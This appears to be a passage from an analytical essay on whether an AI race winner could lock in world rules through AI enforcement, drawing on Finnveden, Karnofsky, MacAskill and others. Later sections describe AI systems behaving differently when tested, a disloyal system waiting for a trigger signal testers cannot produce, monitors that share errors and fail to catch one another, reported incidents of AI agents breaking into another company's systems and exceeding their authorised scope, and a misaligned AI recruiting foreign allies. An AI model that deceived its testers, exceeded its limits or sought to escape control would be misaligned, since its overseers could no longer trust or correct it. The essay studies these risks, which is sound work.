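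Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to let outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties and to share their most capable systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. The Pentagon was able to dismiss Anthropic in 2026 because other companies had comparable models to sell. If one company were far enough ahead to lead the world, its own government might have no adequate replacement for it.

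## Whether AI systems could keep the rules in force

Past victors' rules sometimes lapsed because the victors' own later governments dropped them. If AI systems enforced the rules, later governments might be unable to drop them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

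Their claim is about what is feasible, and they only briefly discuss how likely anyone is to do it. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, but not superintelligence. They also assume that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. Their argument therefore roughly takes the first four links of the chain as given.

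The institution then has to preserve a detailed statement of its goals, its AI systems have to keep carrying out those goals, and nobody must be able to disrupt it. Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about preservation and disruption solid. They are somewhat less certain that the systems would carry out the goals faithfully for so long.

### What ended past regimes

Past governments have all been unstable in the long run. Finnveden and colleagues think this is weaker evidence against permanent rules than it seems, because AGI could remove the main causes of that instability.

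| Cause of change | Example | How AI is meant to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government or something similar leaves no outside power |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed course in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems do not age, and spare copies survive accidents and assassins |
| Social and technological change | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | A dominant institution is too strong for a new technology to tip the balance |
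| Internal revolt | Soldiers join a coup or let it happen | AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials |

The answers on foreign intervention and new technology depend less on AI than on the institution already being dominant. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that a world government would be feasible if enough of the world wanted one. A victor that had left China or Russia its nuclear weapons would not have that dominance. Even a peaceful outsider can unsettle a regime. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, says Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns, but its government took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

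The deaths of leaders may matter less than they seem to. Caplan thought succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China, but an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. In a democracy, elections replace leaders long before they die. An AI system would protect a rule from the next president only if it obeyed the original rule rather than whoever held office.

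AI would help a ruler most against revolt, because the ruler would no longer depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse orders. If AI systems also ran power stations and factories, the population could no longer bring down the regime by refusing to work. People could harm the regime only by taking action against it, which it could watch for.

Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme version in which a separate AI system watches each person all the time. In 2022, hardware with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain could be rented for $10 an hour. At that price, watching 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, more than six times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has fallen 6- to 300-fold per decade. After ten more years at those rates, the annual cost would be between $2.3 trillion and $117 trillion.

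They think much less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop others from building weapons that could destroy or rival it, and from leaving for parts of space it does not govern. A victor that only wanted to enforce the ban on large training runs could watch chip factories and data centres and leave most people alone.

### Preserving the rules

Written rules leave gaps. The UN Charter, for example, does not specify whether a cyberattack that blacks out a city counts as an armed attack, and nobody can now ask the people who wrote it. An institution with AGI could store an interpreter along with its rules. The founders would discuss the rules and many borderline cases with an AI system, then keep a copy of it to answer later questions. If engineers learned to run a working simulation of a particular human brain, the founders could even store simulations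 of their own brains.

The stored files would also have to survive physical damage. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and go by the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupt in a given year, and damage to one copy does not make damage to another more likely. With three copies, the majority is wrong if two or all three are corrupt:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

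That is a 0.03% chance, which falls to about 0.001% with five copies. The last column of the table applies if a machine compares the copies once a year and replaces any that differ from the majority.

| Copies | Chance in one year that the majority is corrupt | Time until failure is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 69 years |
| 3 | 0.03% | 2,300 years |
| 5 | 0.001% | 70,000 years |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 2 million years |
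| 9 | 0.000001% | 57 million years |

Each extra pair of copies multiplies the lifetime by about thirty, so a handful of copies is enough for the very long periods that Finnveden and colleagues discuss. Without yearly repair, each copy would have a 63% chance of being corrupt after a century, and a majority of three would have a 70% chance of being wrong, which is worse than a single copy.

The same method protects calculations. The institution can run each part of a calculation on several machines and pass on the most common answer. The extra hardware needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation of a trillion steps needs about twice as much extra hardware per step as one of a million. Storage needs even less redundancy, because modern error-correcting codes can make errors as rare as the institution wants while increasing the size of a long file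 by only a constant factor.

An earthquake or fire could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would spread copies around the world. Only a global disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 for the chance that a natural disaster this century will kill all humans or ruin civilisation beyond recovery. If that risk stayed constant, the chance that such a disaster had happened would reach 50% after about 690,000 years. They expect an AI-run society to last longer, because pandemics would not affect it and it could run on nuclear power if an asteroid or volcano filled the sky with dust.

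This part of the argument is convincing, but it shows only that the text of the rules would be preserved. A treaty's text can survive after states stop enforcing it, as happened with the Treaty of Versailles.

### Carrying out the rules

A perfect copy of the founders' goals is of little use if the AI systems that act on it gradually come to pursue different goals. Human goals change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. Finnveden and colleagues see no fundamental reason why an AI system should change in all these ways, but it would have to keep learning about the world to act in it. If engineers could store its goals separately from everything else it knew, learning would not change them. In humans, however, values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if AI systems are similar, new experience might occasionally change their goals. The concepts used to state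 a goal can also shift.

A ban on training any model with more than 10^27 calculations shows how an institution might guard against drift in its AI interpreter. Suppose that, eighty years after the institution is founded, a laboratory trains a thousand small models, each well below the limit, and joins them into one very powerful system. The inspectors cannot tell whether the ban covers it. The institution starts several fresh copies of the original interpreter, which have had no chance to drift. It tells them only the facts they need, in different orders, and some of the copies advise on how to brief the others. If the copies agree, their answer becomes the ruling. Otherwise, the institution chooses a safe but imperfect option, such as forbidding anyone to run the new system.

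The inspectors would themselves be AI systems that had learned a great deal on the job. The institution could often reset them to an earlier, thoroughly tested state. Where the work required long experience, other systems with less exposure to the material would check the inspectors' actions and stop any dangerous ones. Where the inspectors drifted randomly, many systems with slightly different histories could judge the same case and vote.

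Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they admit they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

### Copies that share a flaw

The calculation with three and five copies assumes that damage to one copy is independent of damage to the others. Finnveden and colleagues call this a fair assumption for small hardware errors but say it fails for larger disturbances. Suppose that, besides the separate 1% risks, there is a 0.1% chance each year that something corrupts every copy in the same way. The chance of failure then reaches 50% after about 690 years, whether the institution keeps five copies or nine, because extra copies do not reduce the shared risk.

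A vote among AI systems is much more exposed to this problem than a vote among stored files. Identical systems that read the same misleading evidence will tend to reach the same wrong conclusion. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of AI in competition mathematics, gives a formula for how many independent votes a group is really worth:

effective votes = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between the voters' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. With a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, and a million votes to only 3.3. The study also tested a remedy, giving each attempt a different strategy for solving the problem, but it did not work. This is some evidence against the idea that an institution could get independent judgments from copies of one interpreter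 by briefing them differently, though solving mathematics problems is very different from interpreting a treaty.

Using models of different designs does not solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was correct 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option, which could outvote the correct one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. If that trend continues, better AI judges will be right more often but will check one another less effectively. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), AI judges from different companies were about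 as correlated as judges from the same company.

Shared errors matter most where one system is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose an AI inspector makes a dangerous decision once in 1,000 cases and its supervisor misses 1% of those decisions. A dangerous decision then gets through once in 100,000 cases. If the supervisor is a near copy of the inspector and misses half of them, one gets through once in 2,000 cases.

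The rules can stay stable even if every copy shares an error. If all the copies misread the ban in the same way, the institution will enforce that misreading consistently for centuries. The founders' intention would be lost, but other countries would still live under a fixed rule. A rival who discovered the shared flaw would be a greater threat to the rules, because a trick that fooled one inspector would fool them all. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need, since some attacks might do worldwide damage only if power were very centralised.

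### Cases nobody foresaw

An institution with fixed goals will eventually face situations in which it is unclear what those goals require. Finnveden and colleagues reply that it could choose a cautious option, train simple AI systems to recognise troubling information, and keep that information from its other AI systems. A very conservative institution could forbid philosophical investigations that might lead its systems to doubt its principles. It could even stop all technological and social change so that no new dilemmas arose. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a society could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because complete stagnation would be one way to do it.

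An institution does not always have a cautious option, however. Suppose it enforces a ban on taking territory by force, and two states each accuse the other of crossing the border first. If its interpreters cannot agree on who attacked and it freezes both armies in place, the attacker keeps any territory it took. Stagnation avoids such cases only if the institution can impose it on everyone. If it halted its own research while a rival continued, the rival would gain the growth advantage that Gilpin thought brings down leading states.

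Some rules also have to change to survive. By 1971, for example, the United States no longer had enough gold to keep its promise to sell it at a fixed price. An AI system that perfectly followed orders to keep selling would have run out of gold, and the rule would have ended anyway. If the founders had instead told it to keep exchange rates stable by whatever means worked, it might have raised the gold price in time, but that would have changed the original rule.

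Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. It could also add stability gradually, planning at first for a few decades and later for centuries, as its founders became surer of what they wanted. That would make a durable order easier to start and less likely to preserve an early mistake. But such an arrangement would mostly preserve the procedure for changing the rules. A victor that wanted to fix particular borders or privileges would have to stop those who lost by them from controlling that procedure, as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have done with amendments to the UN Charter.

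Moral reflection could also undo the victor's advantage. Finnveden and colleagues think all institutions that reflected seriously might end up behaving similarly, whatever values they started with. If so, only an institution that refused to reflect could keep its founder's values forever.

### Competition from outside

Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, considers lock-in one of the two weakest points in his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he calls his earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says that most of his argument would survive without lock-in. He asks why emperors and dictators who wanted to keep things as they were could not. Much of his answer matches the list in *AGI and Lock-in*. Rulers died, generations replaced one another, and natural events disrupted societies. Governments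 also could not see or control most of what went on, and many wanted to improve things rather than preserve them.

Karnofsky thinks technology could greatly weaken all these causes, but he is much less sure about competition between societies. A government with complete control at home can still be attacked, and advanced technology gives its rivals better weapons too. He suggests some ways the competition might end. If a few months' lead in AI became equivalent to several centuries of scientific progress, one power might absorb the rest. The major powers might instead divide the available territory, including in space, and find a way to enforce the division. Or defence might prove so much easier than attack that nobody could dislodge a society once it had settled somewhere.

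Only the first of these amounts to winning an AI race. Under the other two, several powers each fix the rules in their own territory, and the only international rule is that they leave one another alone. Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest that countries with different values could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise. The most stable order might therefore come from an agreement between rivals.

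Competition also limits how well AI could keep rules locked in after the leader loses its superiority. AI enforcers could protect a rule very well from the next election, because that threat comes from inside the state that controls them. Once the leader's superiority ended, the same enforcers would face other states with their own AI. They could keep enforcing the rule only if they commanded more force than those states, in which case the leader's superiority would have passed to its machines rather than ended.

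Karnofsky and *AGI and Lock-in* both argue that some kind of lock-in will happen sooner or later, because a society could lock in its rules in any year and, once it had, might never go back. If the chance were only 0.1% a year, there would be a 63% chance of it happening within a thousand years. This is a reasonable argument about the very long run, provided such states are impossible to leave. It gives no reason to expect that the winner of an AI race in this century would be the one whose rules were fixed.

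The philosopher William MacAskill makes a more recent case in *Persistent Path-Dependence*. Forethought's summary of the paper, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists several possible causes of very long-lasting effects, including institutions enforced by AGI, a worldwide concentration of power, the settlement of space and the first immortal beings. MacAskill is not confident that any of them will happen. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variation in how good the future turns out to be. This is a judgment, not a figure derived from data, but it is far more modest than a claim that the winner will decide everything.

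The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that nothing would last forever, because even a power that dominated the Earth for a very long time would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues also consider aliens the most likely threat to an otherwise stable order. But competition a billion years away would matter little to a government deciding whether to submit to an AI leader.

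### Obedience as the condition

All of this assumes that the AI systems do what the institution intends. Disobedient machines would be less useful to a victor than ordinary soldiers, whose need for food and pay gives the victor some leverage over them. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that people currently know less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling humans, and that nobody has solved the alignment problem.

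They argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem. Human-level systems would be enough, so the institution would not have to control anything smarter than its founders. A dominant institution could ban competing AI, which would let it use slow and expensive methods to check its own. The systems' values would not have to match the founders' exactly, as long as the systems stopped every serious breach of the rules. An AI system might be more reliable than a human official, because engineers could test it in thousands of simulated crises and perhaps inspect its reasoning.

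Rendall and colleagues point out that tests can mislead, because many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training, and current frontier systems can frequently tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result. Finnveden and colleagues answer that testers at least as capable as the system will notice any clue that gives the test away. But they add that a disloyal system could defeat even good testers by behaving perfectly until it saw a signal they could not produce, such as the factors of an enormous number that nobody knew how to factorise. The institution would then have to supervise the system whenever something unprecedented appeared, or find the plan by examining the system's internal workings. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for such transparency could achieve it.

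An institution can use trusted AI systems to check new ones, but people must first decide whether the original system deserves trust. If it was secretly disloyal, its copies would share its goals and approve one another. Making more copies and resetting them more often would then preserve the disloyalty as effectively as it would otherwise preserve the founders' rules.

Two events in 2026 are evidence of how close developers are to making AI systems obey reliably. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In September, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

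Rendall and colleagues cite reports on the Hugging Face incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. The events show that one of the leading developers could not yet count on its most capable systems to stay within their limits, and a victor that had handed its army to such systems would have been in serious trouble. They do not show that the systems had lasting goals of their own, or that later ones will be equally unreliable. The kind of institution Finnveden and colleagues imagine could spend decades studying a single model before relying on it, whereas OpenAI was developing a new one every few months in a competitive market. OpenAI's decision to shelve the model counts slightly in favour of testing, since the company found the problem before the public release, but it is not evidence about faults that the tests missed.

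Rendall and colleagues warn that a system that is aligned at first may not stay aligned, particularly if it has to compete with powerful systems that are not. They also fear that a few good decades with AI could make states complacent, just as, in their view, the absence of nuclear war so far has led states to behave as if deterrence will work for ever. They quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggests that a misaligned system could seek allies by sending copies of its code to foreign governments with little to lose and promising to help them dominate the world.

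### A race that no human wins

Developers who want to be first have less time to make their AI systems obedient. Rendall and colleagues argue that building AGI is faster and easier without regard for safety, so those who ignore safety may get there first. In the worst case, they write, "AI itself wins the race, and all humanity loses." A race would also divert money and people from alignment research, encourage secrecy, and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on a problem that threatens both countries.

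Researchers disagree about how likely this is. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. This shows that the concern is common in the field, but it is not a forecast that AI will take over, since a system can seek power without getting it.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on the probability, but they argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage should also expect a high risk of losing control of it. The damage would be greater because a system able to defeat every foreign army could defeat its owner's army too. Loss of control would also be more likely, because the advantage would be decisive only if AI improved so fast that no rival could keep up or intervene in time. At that speed, methods that controlled one model might fail on a successor many times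 more capable, and engineers would have little time to find new ones.

Rendall and colleagues' argument is weaker if a lead can become decisive slowly. They consider this unlikely because rivals would see the outcome coming and the technology would spread. But a leader with most of the world's advanced chips might stay ahead for many years, as Sytsma's model allows, and could use some of those chips to study its AI systems. Aschenbrenner argued for racing partly because he thought a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed Washington would treat safety as an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned.

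A government may still decide to take the risk. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, after which either China would dominate or nobody would be in control. A government that considers all these outcomes equally bad will build it, because 10% is less than 20%. But haste can raise the chance of losing control. If racing raised it to 25%, the same government would do better to hold back. It would also hold back if inspections convinced it that the chance of a Chinese superintelligence was below 10%.

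Katzke and Futerman add that a state could win the race and keep control of its AI but still lose its political system. The few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that the state had over foreigners, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed. To prevent this, the AI would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, as a good soldier refuses an illegal order. A victor would probably want a different kind of obedience. If the AI followed every order from the president, each new president could abandon the rules. Making it follow only the founders' text could protect the rules from all later presidents, but then nobody could order it to correct a mistake in the text.
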